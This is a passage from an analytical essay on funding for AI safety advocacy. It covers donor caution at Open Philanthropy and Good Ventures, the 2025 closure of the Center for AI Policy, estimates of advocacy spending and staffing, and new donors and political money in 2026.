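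A commenter found this unimpressive. By their count, ControlAI's supporters included only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons, about as many as the 33 who had recently signed a motion about the dangers of chatbots. The commenter looked up five supporters and found that only one had spoken about superintelligence. So politicians were willing to hear about extinction, contrary to the experts' prediction, but few seem to have made it a priority. Alfour didn't identify the experts or connect their advice to a funder, so it may have reflected their own opinions.

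### The case for holding some people back

An inexperienced advocate can do lasting damage. A staffer who hears a confused or exaggerated argument may refuse the next meeting and tell colleagues that the whole field is unserious. This also hurts everyone else who wants to raise the subject, so an advocate who considers only their own chances will take more risks than the field as a whole should want. The second critic recognized this problem, writing that people who understood AI's risks often had no policy experience, that people with policy experience had often only just begun to think about AI, and that Open Philanthropy's gatekeeping might sometimes have prevented harm.

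The Open Philanthropy employee who commented on advocacy had similar concerns. The employee was "very, very nervous" about winning quick victories with bad arguments, and thought that who did the work mattered especially where a mistake could spoil things for others. The employee thought the ideal people for congressional outreach were those who had already done that kind of work for a long time. The employee also named advocacy groups they approved of, including the Center for AI Policy, which Open Philanthropy did not fund and which later closed. This approval is hard to reconcile with a general hostility to talking to lawmakers, but it fits the complaint that an organization could have the staff's good opinion and still not get a grant.

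Hardly anyone in the field has experience with Congress, and newcomers cannot gain it if only experienced people may approach Congress. A funder worried about bad messengers can ease this shortage by paying to train them or pair them with former staffers, but not by warning alone. Open Philanthropy did support training through the Horizon fellowships.

Muehlhauser's comments suggest that he did not want people to keep quiet. In 2025, he wrote that anyone who believed superintelligence would kill everyone should be encouraged to argue it "loudly and repeatedly", because the greatest obstacle to reducing the risk was a lack of political will. He also thought that most concrete progress came from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years. Yudkowsky had suggested that effective altruists spoke mildly about the danger because of what they could say in polite company. Muehlhauser replied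 that, in his own case, the difference was mainly about how confident anyone could be in predictions about poorly understood technology. Uncertainty and fear of a funder can both make people write cautiously, so the mild language of many policy groups is not good evidence of a chilling effect.

### Staff and grantees who criticized AI companies

In January 2025, Muehlhauser posted his colleague's list of staff and grantees who had voiced criticism, because some people doubted that such criticism was common. After a reader questioned some of the names, he withdrew the two journalists and replaced them with a critical post by Matt Reardon, a grantee. He defended including Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center by saying that Open Philanthropy had funded the center before and might again. Neyman is still a weak example, because the center had mostly been avoiding Open Philanthropy's money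 due to personal conflicts of interest.

Even with these corrections, the list rules out a general ban on criticizing the companies, which Habryka had not alleged. He wrote in 2024 that Open Philanthropy had once been very sensitive about such criticism but had become more reasonable, and was fairly comfortable with attacks on OpenAI after the board crisis. He thought criticizing Anthropic was slightly risky, particularly for someone who called the company harmful without also offering some praise.

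The list can't show how many people kept quiet, because it includes only those who spoke. It also covers criticism of companies rather than donors. In November 2024, Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy gladly worked with its own critics but that Good Ventures was much less tolerant of people who criticized it or Moskovitz. A list of grantees who had publicly criticized the donors and then had their grants renewed would be more direct evidence of whether the donors tolerate criticism.

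Coefficient Giving leaders Berger and Oehlsen wrote that the organization had aimed to give grantees substantial flexibility, and had funded many who disagreed about both the dangers of AI and the remedies. They considered this disagreement a strength. But they were describing the early years of its AI grantmaking, before the donors became, in Habryka's view, more cautious.

### When foundations paid for civil rights work

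Scholars have studied funders' influence on social movements for decades, most closely in the American civil rights movement. In *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), the sociologists J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert compared foundation grants to Black civil rights groups with the history of the movement's protests. They found that foundations had mostly reacted to protest rather than started it. The foundations favored moderate groups and organizations with professional staff, and their money helped make the movement as a whole more professional. But professional groups also helped secure and enforce the protesters' gains, and the later decline in protest had other causes too, so Jenkins and Eckert did not conclude that the foundations had simply bought the movement off.

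The foundations could draw activists away from protest without forbidding anything, because activists who wanted a salary could find one more easily in a law office or a research department than in a protest group. Something similar could happen in AI safety if a donor readily funds research and fellowships but hesitates to fund outspoken campaigners.

In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), political scientist Megan Ming Francis examined the relationship between the NAACP and the Garland Fund, a small left-wing foundation. In the 1920s, the NAACP, the country's leading civil rights organization, was campaigning against lynching and mob violence, while the fund was more interested in labor and education. Francis argues from their correspondence and other records that the fund's money helped move the NAACP's agenda away from racial violence and toward segregated schools. She calls this "movement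 capture", in which funders use their leverage to change a vulnerable organization's priorities. The campaign against segregated schools eventually led to the Supreme Court's decision in *Brown v. Board of Education*. An agenda shaped by a funder can therefore achieve a great deal, even though the work it displaced may have been more urgent to the people the movement served.

Neither case matches AI safety very closely. The civil rights movement had a mass following before the large foundations arrived, so researchers could observe what the foundations' money changed. AI safety groups have depended on wealthy donors for most of their existence. The scholarly study *AI Extreme Risk Philanthropic Sector* lists closeness to major donors as one reason the community gained influence in leading AI organizations during the 2010s. Good Ventures had no large independent movement to tame, and many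 of the people it funded had preferred research to campaigning from the start. The Garland Fund also promoted its own program, while the complaint about Good Ventures is that it left people guessing about what it would refuse to fund.

### Evidence that could settle the matter

Francis could read the correspondence between the funder and the grantee. Comparable evidence here would be dated drafts and emails in which a group dropped a project and cited the funder's likely reaction. Habryka's stories may rest on such documents, but none appear to be public.

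An anonymous survey by an outside researcher would reach more people. The researcher could ask grantees, rejected applicants and people who decided not to apply whether they had dropped or changed a project because of how a particular funder might react. Surveying only current grantees would miss many of those with the most to report. The researcher could then show descriptions of the abandoned projects to Good Ventures and ask which ones it would have refused. Clearer rules could have saved the projects it would have accepted, because those groups had misjudged the donor. The other groups had understood the donor correctly and needed a different one. No such survey seems to exist for AI safety.

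If fear of Good Ventures had been holding back conservative founders, more of them should have applied after October 2025, when Good Ventures became willing to consider a wider range of their work. An increase could also reflect the Republican victories of 2024, which had already given everyone in AI policy a reason to work with the right. Comparing the increase with the change in applications to funders that had never had such limits would partly correct for this. Coefficient Giving has the figures for its own applications but does not appear to have published them.

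## How much money reaches AI safety advocacy and why the Center for AI Policy closed

Nobody has counted the advocacy projects that people gave up because they feared a donor's reaction, but Jason Green-Lowe and Tristan Williams have tried to estimate how much the AI safety field spends on advocacy. Green-Lowe was executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied Congress for strict AI safety laws until it ran out of money in 2025, and Williams was a research fellow there. Their figures are the most detailed available, but both were already convinced that advocacy was underfunded.

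### A small share of an uncertain total

In September 2025, Williams looked through the grants that AI safety funders list publicly and estimated that less than 2% of the money went to direct advocacy, meaning the kind of lobbying that 501(c)(4) groups do, such as asking officials to support a bill. Williams had not done a full calculation and thought the true share was almost certainly higher, because the lists omit individual donors and some of the funders' own grants. A few funders say that political advocacy is the kind of grant they might not report. Allowing for these gaps, Williams was 90% confident that the share was between 1% and 15%.

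The best guess of 2.5% came from someone else, an unnamed person familiar with AI safety funding who thought the share was probably between 1% and 10%. Williams combined it with a guess that the whole field spends about $800 million a year, which gives $20 million for advocacy. But Williams thought the total could be anywhere from $400 million to $2 billion, so the result varies enormously:

| Advocacy's share | If the field spends $400 million | If it spends $800 million | If it spends $2 billion |
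|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4 million | $8 million | $20 million |
| 2.5% | $10 million | $20 million | $50 million |
| 10% | $40 million | $80 million | $200 million |
| 15% | $60 million | $120 million | $300 million |

Even without the last row, the figures range from $4 million, enough to fund two or three groups of CAIP's size, to $200 million, enough to fund more than a hundred. The extremes are unlikely, because both guesses would have to be far off in the same direction.

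A person familiar with the funding told Williams that advocacy, defined more broadly, probably received 5–15% of the money. The broader definition might include a research report that argues for a policy if its publisher also takes it to congressional staff.

No newer estimate of advocacy's share seems to exist, but the total has grown. Manifund's table of AI safety funders adds up to about $570 million for 2025, including $409 million from Coefficient Giving. The funders' expected giving for 2026 adds up to about $1.85 billion. If 2.5% still went to direct advocacy, it would have received about $14 million in 2025 and would receive about $46 million in 2026. The 2026 figure relies on forecasts, and new donors may favor lobbying more or less than earlier ones did. Unlisted grants also remain a problem, because the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts only Coefficient Giving's public grants,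 and its author did not know how much the others came to.

### Three researchers for every advocate

In spring 2025, Green-Lowe counted the researchers and advocates at organizations working on AI governance in the United States. He went through the organizations' websites and LinkedIn profiles and sorted their staff by job title. He classified "fellows" and "policy analysts" as researchers, and "communications directors" and "government relations associates" as advocates. He divided managers and support staff according to what their organizations did. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

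Most of Green-Lowe's choices about whom to leave out lowered the ratio of researchers to advocates. He excluded technical researchers, British institutes and the 22 employees of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Counting Epoch's staff as researchers would have raised the ratio to about 4. But he also excluded CAIP's own ten employees, since he expected them to lose their jobs soon. Counting all ten as advocates would have lowered the ratio to about 3.1, so the result does not depend much on any one of these decisions. Outsiders can't easily check the rest, because Green-Lowe did not publish his list. He offered to share it only with people he trusted because some of the organizations avoid being known for AI safety.

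A bigger difficulty is that many researchers also brief officials, which blurs the line between the two jobs. Green-Lowe tried assuming that every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and was half as effective at it as a full-time advocate. That left about 180 researchers and 65 advocates, still almost three to one. At the same effectiveness, researchers would have to spend nearly half their time on advocacy for the numbers to be equal. Williams thought five to one was more realistic for governance, and guessed 13 to one for the whole field including technical research. But Williams also acknowledged that large research institutes such as RAND are hard to classify because they coordinate some of their work with policymakers.

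People have since repeated the ratio without doing a new count. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a mid-2026 post by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, repeats the figure of 3.6 and estimates that about a fifth of the roughly 500 people in AI governance do outreach, which is the proportion that 3.6 to one implies.

The headcount provides a rough check on Williams's $20 million. CAIP's minimum budget came to $160,000 per employee, so 56 advocates would cost about $9 million at that rate. The total could be higher, because CAIP said it paid well below market rates and other groups may spend more on events and advertising. But a total of $20 million would require about $360,000 per advocate, which is high but possible for a group that hires experienced lobbyists. The top half of Williams's range therefore looks unlikely, at least for the United States in early 2025.

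Green-Lowe thought the ratio should be reversed, because governance research affects AI companies only if somebody uses it to change the law. Its value therefore depends on how many people are doing that. In a reply to a reader, Green-Lowe wrote that the 200th study of AI's risks has little leverage if only 60 advocates can use it.

One forum commenter objected that a field should propose many more policies than it drafts, because a few policies probably matter far more than the rest and some promising ones may turn out to be harmful. On this view, most ideas should be dropped along the way. Green-Lowe answered that he didn't mind having five or ten times as many ideas, only spending five or ten times as much time on them, because thinking of a policy should be quick compared with writing the bill.

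That is a reasonable reply, but finding the right balance requires knowing what an extra advocate achieves, which a ratio of jobs doesn't show. The CeSIA post cites a study by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. The post concludes that a single meeting with an official does almost nothing, and that funders should pay for several groups to deliver the same message repeatedly. A skeptical donor could conclude from the same result that changing minds is very expensive.

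### The people who judge the proposals

Green-Lowe suspected that funders preferred research because they had hired researchers. He reviewed the public biographies of grantmaking staff at five large funders: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and Longview Philanthropy. He found one person with clear expertise in political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with minor experience such as internships. He counted each borderline case as half an expert and each of the ten as 15% of one, for a total of five. A similar method gave 19 researchers, nearly four for every advocacy expert.

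Funders told Green-Lowe that they consulted outside experts. He replied that some of these advisers were new to Washington themselves, and that a grantmaker could ignore an outsider's advice much more easily than a manager's. One grant manager who read his draft said that public complaints like this could make it harder to recruit people with political experience. Some funders were already recruiting such people. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after turning CAIP down.

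The similarity between the two ratios is some evidence that the staff's backgrounds shaped the funding pattern, but the influence could run the other way, since a foundation that wanted to fund research would hire people who understood it. Either way, a preference for research is different from reputational caution, because a former researcher who finds research proposals more convincing would choose them even if every grant were secret.

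### What CAIP tried to do

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. It announced that it wanted to give the US government a "stop button for AI". It proposed a federal authority that would monitor specialized computer chips, license the most advanced systems and could shut down development in a clear emergency. Developers would be strictly liable for extreme harms, so they would have to pay even if nobody proved negligence. CAIP would also tell officials openly that it was worried about human extinction.

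The Center for AI Policy, the bluntest lobbying group in the field, got its first money from Lightspeed Grants and private donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund later supported it several times. Habryka, who had worked on both funds, said that Open Philanthropy had refused to back them.

By early 2025, CAIP had ten employees and needed at least $1.6 million a year. Two lobbyists covered all 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. Green-Lowe thought he couldn't cut much, because lobbyists also needed policy experts to answer questions and organizers to show that the group represented somebody. CAIP had tried offering lower salaries in 2024, but the candidates it attracted had serious problems.

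In less than two years, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices, most of them in its second year. Green-Lowe said CAIP saw most of the people responsible for AI policy in Congress about once a quarter. But 406 meetings over eight quarters is only about 50 per quarter, so its regular contacts were probably a small group.

CAIP's best evidence of influence is that congressional offices accepted its edits to draft bills in three cases. Green-Lowe wrote that changes of this kind would give a safety office more power, protect its officials' financial independence, or assign new powers to an agency that could use them well. None of the bills passed, which he attributed to an unusually unproductive Congress. He would not name the offices because that would break Washington's norms, so outsiders cannot confirm how much the edits mattered.

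Other achievements are easier to verify. CAIP endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop ways for companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers. Green-Lowe thought it was absurd that nobody else had endorsed such an uncontroversial bill. CAIP's endorsement was useful if other groups had overlooked the bill, but less so if they had decided it wouldn't pass.

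CAIP also wrote a complete model bill, which it published in April 2024. A revised version a year later relied more on private auditors and less on regulators, to make it more acceptable to Republicans. Williams considered this work one of the biggest losses from the closure, because no other advocacy group seemed to be drafting laws that ambitious. When asked whether CAIP had made a difference, Williams said nobody really knew. The group had mostly been building relationships that it hoped to use later.

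### How the money ran out

In 2024, CAIP could hardly hire fast enough to use the money it was offered. Several donors wrote six-figure checks after half-hour Zoom calls. Green-Lowe estimated that it took about 80 hours to find a new employee and about one hour to raise that person's salary for the year. In 2025, CAIP's funding fell by more than half, and Green-Lowe wrote that its reputation among donors had "quietly plummeted".

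Green-Lowe listed eight funders who had turned CAIP down, including Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The list also included Manifund, but someone there replied that they had not spoken with CAIP before. Manifund could send only a limited amount to 501(c)(4) groups, but it was willing to use at least $50,000 of that allowance to pass on donations if CAIP raised that much through its platform.

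In May 2025, CAIP had about $150,000 left, enough for roughly five weeks of spending, and Green-Lowe appealed to readers of the EA Forum and LessWrong for donations. At least one person gave $10,000. By June, CAIP could no longer pay anyone and had stopped operating.

Green-Lowe later published the final messages from several funders. Open Philanthropy wrote that it thought highly of CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its political skills and did not find its lobbying record strong enough. It also mentioned an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups, because "heightened sensitivities" and worse tax treatment made money for them scarce. Longview said that CAIP was doing good work, but that AI policy had more promising opportunities than Longview's donors could fund. Macroscopic gave no reason.

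These answers frustrated Green-Lowe because they contained no targets. He did not know how many meetings, bill edits or news stories a funder expected for the roughly $2 million that the movement had spent on CAIP. He had helped run grant competitions for homeless shelters for years, where every applicant knew how many points each result was worth, and he wanted AI safety funders to publish similar scoring rules. One grantmaker told him that advocates might then fill their calendars by meeting unimportant staffers. Green-Lowe thought a funder could solve this by scoring the quality of meetings too. That quality would be hard for an outsider to judge, since CAIP could not reveal whose bills it had edited.

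### CAIP's own mistakes

Williams began writing about the closure believing that funders broadly opposed advocacy. Several people who knew the funding world said that CAIP's own problems had mattered more, and Williams partly came to agree. The most common criticism was that CAIP had hired too quickly. Some employees did not suit their jobs, and the team lacked important skills such as technical expertise. A reorganization helped, but it left some people in roles that didn't match their backgrounds. The staff also disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early.

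Thomas Larsen, CAIP's first chief executive, left in spring 2024. A forum commenter guessed that funders had trusted CAIP largely because they knew Larsen. Green-Lowe agreed with another reader that funders had given his departure far too much weight, and said Larsen had left mostly for private reasons. The timing fits the commenter's guess fairly well, since donors who had already given for 2024 would have reconsidered only when CAIP asked them to renew. But it also fits other explanations, and none of the published refusals mentions Larsen.

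Another forum commenter warned that small donors take a risk when they fund a group that all the major funders have rejected, because those funders usually know more and have good reasons not to criticize a group in public. The commenter also doubted that political difficulty was the main reason funders rejected CAIP, because a constrained funder could have recommended it to private donors who didn't mind the political risk.

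Green-Lowe replied that he would probably have accepted the decision if anyone had told him whom CAIP had offended or which of its proposals were unrealistic, but nobody had. The eight refusals are weaker evidence than they appear, because the funders were not judging independently. Some told CAIP they had heard from third parties that it wasn't a good opportunity, and one adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted mainly deferring to people in Washington. A few well-connected critics could have influenced where most of the field's money went, and though they may well have been right, CAIP had no way to answer them.

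CAIP's income fell because the donors who had supported it in 2024 did not give as much again. Open Philanthropy had never funded CAIP, so its refusal can't explain the drop. Good Ventures' caution could at most help explain why no larger donor made up the shortfall.

### The high bar for lobbying

Williams still thought funders had set their standards for advocacy too high. They expected outstanding leaders and staff with long experience in AI safety or Congress. Newcomers could hardly meet this standard, and even long experience wasn't always enough. Green-Lowe described a senior director at the Brookings Institution with more than 15 years in public advocacy who wanted to start an AI safety communications project. After several weeks of discussions, Open Philanthropy turned the project down without a detailed explanation.

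Funders had two main reasons for demanding so much. The first was that a weak group might use up the limited time officials have for AI safety. Williams thought this worry was mostly mistaken, because a good event can make a politician more interested in the next one. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who visited CAIP's demonstration of AI risks in 2025, later attended other AI safety events.

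Williams took the second reason more seriously. Bad advocacy could make AI safety a partisan issue or lead Congress to pass a flawed law that it would be unlikely to repeal. CAIP tried to reduce this risk by building relationships with both parties, and it had staff who had worked for Republicans as well as Democrats. Williams also argued that AI was becoming a political issue whether or not safety groups took part, so funders should compare the risk of advocacy with the risk of leaving the subject to others. The CeSIA post goes further, arguing that AI policy is already partisan and the rules already flawed, so advocacy can do less further damage. But the issue could still become more partisan, and a funder could reasonably want to keep clumsy lobbyists away from Congress.

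Tax law also made it harder for CAIP to raise money. A private donor had pledged money to a 501(c)(3) partner organization that CAIP was setting up, but delays at the Internal Revenue Service held up the gift. CAIP thought such a partner could take over about 40% of its work. Meanwhile, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, CAIP's most reliable institutional supporter, announced limits on its grants to 501(c)(4) groups.

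### Fear of backfire and fear of association

A donor may refuse to fund a lobbying group because its lobbying could do harm, or because being known as its funder could. Only the second reason is reputational caution, and it would disappear if the donor could give in complete secrecy. For example, secrecy would remove a donor's worry about a headline naming him as the billionaire behind a campaign to license AI. It wouldn't reassure a donor who thinks the Center for AI Policy's lobbyists will annoy Republicans and make AI safety look like a Democratic cause.

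Most of the reasons funders gave CAIP would still hold under this test, because doubts about its political skill, its record and its value compared with other groups don't depend on who is paying. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund also worried that CAIP was mixing up ordinary AI failures with the danger of AI killing everyone, and that it would give up honesty to gain influence. He wanted CAIP to be blunter, roughly the opposite of what one would expect from a funder protecting its image.

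The main exception is Open Philanthropy's phrase "heightened sensitivities", which the email did not explain. It probably refers at least partly to donors who were uncomfortable being linked to lobbying, since the email listed tax treatment separately, but it could also cover concern about polarization. If it does refer to those donors, reputational caution helped make money scarcer for all 501(c)(4) groups, and CAIP then lost the competition for what was left.

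A commenter on Green-Lowe's appeal who worked in government relations suspected something similar. They wrote that an effective campaign had tied AI safety groups to their funders, which made federal policy work riskier for prominent donors, and cited Politico's coverage as an example. The commenter did not know whether the campaign had influenced any of CAIP's funders. The donor who gave $10,000 also guessed that institutions were too timid about political work, especially by a group that talked openly about extinction. Neither had inside knowledge of the funding decisions.

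The timing fits this explanation poorly. Politico's articles about Open Philanthropy's network appeared in late 2023, but CAIP raised money easily in 2024. Green-Lowe also claimed that by 2025 journalists had stopped treating AI safety as a billionaires' pet project and begun presenting its advocates as defenders of the public. He was eager to credit CAIP for this change, while one person who read Williams's draft thought reporters had simply turned their attention to the AI companies. Either way, bad press was apparently becoming less of a danger just as CAIP was running out of money.

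Another theory, raised by several forum commenters, is that funders with investments in AI companies do not want to slow those companies down. One of the commenters said that any bias was probably unconscious. Jaan Tallinn does not fit this theory easily, because he invested early in the AI company Anthropic and still helped fund CAIP.

### The grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation

Good Ventures was willing to pay for lobbying. On Open Philanthropy's recommendation, it made a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a 501(c)(4) advocacy group in Washington. Open Philanthropy also supported ARI's 501(c)(3) work. The Good Ventures grant was the only one to a 501(c)(4) AI safety group that Open Philanthropy had disclosed when Williams reviewed the public lists in September 2025. So the donors had not ruled out public association with advocacy either.

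ARI differed from CAIP in several ways that could explain the choice. It had the largest team working on the issue and more people with conventional policy experience, which would matter to a funder worried about political skill. It covered AI's present harms as well as catastrophic risks. According to Green-Lowe, it also focused on moderate bills, such as those giving more money to the federal agency that develops voluntary AI standards, while CAIP campaigned for mandatory rules.

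A donor might have chosen ARI because its lobbyists were more competent, or because the donor was happy to be associated with moderate policies but not with talk of extinction and a government stop button. The grant therefore rules out a general aversion to advocacy, but not caution about the most radical kind. Open Philanthropy's earlier grant to the outspoken Center for AI Safety doesn't rule out such caution either, because it came before Moskovitz, in Habryka's view, became more cautious. A better test would be an application to Open Philanthropy after 2023 from a group as blunt as CAIP with lobbyists as experienced as ARI's, but no such application is publicly known.

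## How far other donors replaced the missing money

When a donor refuses a grant, the field loses money only if nobody else pays. If another donor soon covers the whole amount, the refusal costs the group some worry and a few weeks of fundraising. For any given period,

net loss = money withdrawn × (1 − share replaced)

Estimates of how much of the missing money other donors replaced should count only donations they would not otherwise have made. A supporter who gave $1 million last year and gives the same amount this year has not replaced any of the missing money.

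The delay before replacement money arrives also matters. Suppose a group loses $1 million a year and after nine months finds a donor who gives at a rate of $800,000 a year. The new donor gives $200,000 in the first year, so the group is $800,000 short that year and $200,000 short the next. But it may close before the second year if it can't pay its staff for the first nine months.

Few grantees have published the figures the formula requires, but the net loss of New York University's Wild Animal Welfare Program was probably close to zero, because the Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, took over its support. The Navigation Fund also once announced that it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety, but according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, this seems never to have happened.

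Lightcone lost about $1.5 million a year in funding. In September 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $671,000 for Lightcone from Jaan Tallinn, including $493,000 that it lists separately. If all of this were new money, it would replace about 45% of what Lightcone lost and leave a gap of roughly $830,000 a year. But Tallinn had supported Lightcone for years, so the true share is probably lower. SFF also recommended $3,011,000 for Lightcone from Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation had ruled Lightcone out two years earlier. That is about twice the annual funding Lightcone had lost.

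### What the large donors expect to give

The bulletin's table, last updated on November 1, 2026, covers thirteen funders. Its last column is based partly on how the funders describe their own work and partly on how they have treated advocacy groups such as the Center for AI Policy (CAIP).

| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Funds it, including some lobbying |
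| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Not among its stated priorities |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Advises donors on AI policy, turned CAIP down |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Has an AI governance program, turned CAIP down |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | Governance work, mainly in Europe and Asia |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million | Funds it, with limits on lobbying groups |
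| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | First grants not yet published |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | Fills urgent gaps, policy unclear |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Academic research |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11 million | Mostly career changes and new projects |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | $10 million | Individuals and young organizations |
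| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million | Can pass on limited sums to lobbying groups |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2 million | $4 million | Some governance work |

If these forecasts are right, Coefficient Giving's share will fall from 72% to 54%, and the other funders' combined giving will rise from about $157 million to about $850 million.

The bulletin's notes give several reasons to expect less. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. Its public lists showed only about $287 million for 2026, although they left out roughly $240 million in grants it had announced elsewhere. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down. Macroscopic plans to give "up to" $100 million, and some of that will go to animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is an estimate based partly on $130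 million in grants that the foundation was finalizing in June and had still not listed publicly by November.

Much of the growth is also unlikely to reach lobbyists in Washington. The OpenAI Foundation, Astralis, Schmidt Sciences and BlueDot account for about $380 million of the $850 million, and they mostly prioritize research, training or work in other parts of the world. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely a stake in OpenAI, so it is unlikely to fund a group that campaigns for strict limits on the company.

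### Moskovitz as his own replacement

Tallinn was the only funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2025, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The fund allocated $34.33 million that year, about $29 million of it to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The main round in 2026 came to $63.13 million, with $34.10 million from Tallinn and $29.03 million from Moskovitz. Tallinn gave about as much as in 2025, so the growth came from Moskovitz.

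SFF lists the money under Moskovitz's own name rather than Good Ventures, and it is unclear which of his accounts it comes from. Some of it went to the kinds of groups people had thought he would avoid. The list shows $785,000 from him to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), the right-leaning think tank that received an exit grant from Open Philanthropy, and $480,000 to PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. He also agreed to help fund Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking platform that Habryka announced in July 2026. The launch plan listed about $5 million from him for the first round.

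SFF's method may explain why Moskovitz was willing to do this. Habryka, who helped build it, described it in a 2026 conversation with Chen. Each evaluator ranks the applicants by who should get the first $10,000, the next $10,000, and so on. The donors then decide which evaluators to trust, and before they commit any money, software shows them the resulting grants and what another million dollars would pay for.

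In 2024, Moskovitz complained that he lacked the time to judge every group and that grants kept surprising him. This method saves time and removes some of the surprises, but it doesn't protect him from blame, since SFF publishes his name beside each grant. So by 2026, either he was less worried about these associations than before or he found them easier to accept when he could see them in advance.

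In this part of the field, the new money came from Moskovitz, who was already a donor. Applicants benefited from having a second group of people who could approve funding, but they would still be in trouble if Moskovitz lost interest in AI safety altogether.

### Other donors have their own limits

SFF supports some of the most outspoken advocates, but it became more careful in 2026. Habryka told Chen that SFF had suddenly blocked all advocacy organizations from its speculation grants, the quick grants that groups rely on while they wait for the annual round. He said the block affected about 25 organizations that had expected the money, and he guessed that it delayed $3 million to $10 million. He was also upset by what he described as a permanent ban on anyone who appeared to advocate violence, even through a joke by a fictional character, and he expected such rules to have large chilling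 effects.

Habryka was about to launch a competing platform, and SFF would presumably describe its rules differently. The company that runs SFF's process says it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. But its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged in September that that year's process had caused confusion and delays, and that some applicants never received money that SFF's evaluators had recommended.

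The Future of Life Institute is more comfortable with public campaigning but gives relatively little to other groups. It published eight grants for 2025, totaling $7.08 million, and doesn't accept unsolicited grant requests. It mostly runs campaigns itself, such as the March 2026 statement of principles. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) presents that statement as the work of conservative, progressive and civil society groups.

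The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5–6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its outgoing managers said this was partly because of institutional friction over certain kinds of grants, including those close to policy.

Employees of the AI company Anthropic may become the largest new group of donors. Chen had the impression that employees who could already sell shares planned to give mostly through Longview. Habryka thought they would be disappointed. He said Longview had mostly been limited to grants that looked credible to its donors, and he predicted that advisers would hold back projects that seemed weird or might make another funder angry. If he is right, these employees' donations will be restricted by some of the same caution as Good Ventures' grants, even though the employees did not choose it.

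Lobbying groups depend most on individual donors. Williams's September 2025 review found at least four such groups looking for money, including the AI Policy Network and PauseAI US. A forum commenter later wrote that the AI Policy Network had raised enough for most of 2026. The commenter also thought some gifts to politicians and political committees were about five times as effective as gifts to the best lobbying groups. Lobbyists may therefore also have to compete with candidates for individual donations.

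### Anthropic and the new political money

The largest new source of advocacy money is Public First Action, a bipartisan 501(c)(4) led by two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. It supports AI safeguards and is tied to three super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on election advertising. One backs Republicans, one backs Democrats and one is bipartisan. The network formed to oppose Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by technology investors and OpenAI's president. Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026.

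Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight*, 2026). By the end of June, the group said it had raised more than $80 million, and a person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had not given more (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). At least $60 million had therefore come from other donors. Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million in July and said that Public First Action could use neither gift to influence elections.

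CAIP had closed a year earlier because it lacked its minimum budget of about $1.6 million a year, which the $80 million would have covered for 50 years. Its executive director, Green-Lowe, had warned that closing would damage its relationships with Congress and make progress harder for later advocates. A new organization can't buy those relationships back, even with far more money.

Most of the other donors are anonymous. Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that at least $5.5 million of the money Public First Action passed to its super PACs came from undisclosed donors other than Anthropic. Super PACs have to name their donors, but a 501(c)(4) generally doesn't, so donors who fear being associated with candidates can support them through one without public attention. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the money came from people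 who had refused to support such work openly.

Six people had given directly to the super PACs by then, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later gave $1 million.

This money can also damage a group's reputation. Sledge treats both networks as arms of the AI industry, although they want opposite things. A group that replaces Good Ventures' money with Anthropic's may no longer be accused of serving a Democratic billionaire, but it may be accused of serving a company that it wants the government to regulate. Astralis refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in AI businesses. In October 2026, it said it would by default donate its shares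 in them to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its policy grants would not depend on those companies' success.

### Who pays for work on the right

Muehlhauser had put the money available for right-of-center AI policy work at millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions. These are the clearest examples of such money in 2026:

| Recipient | Source | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
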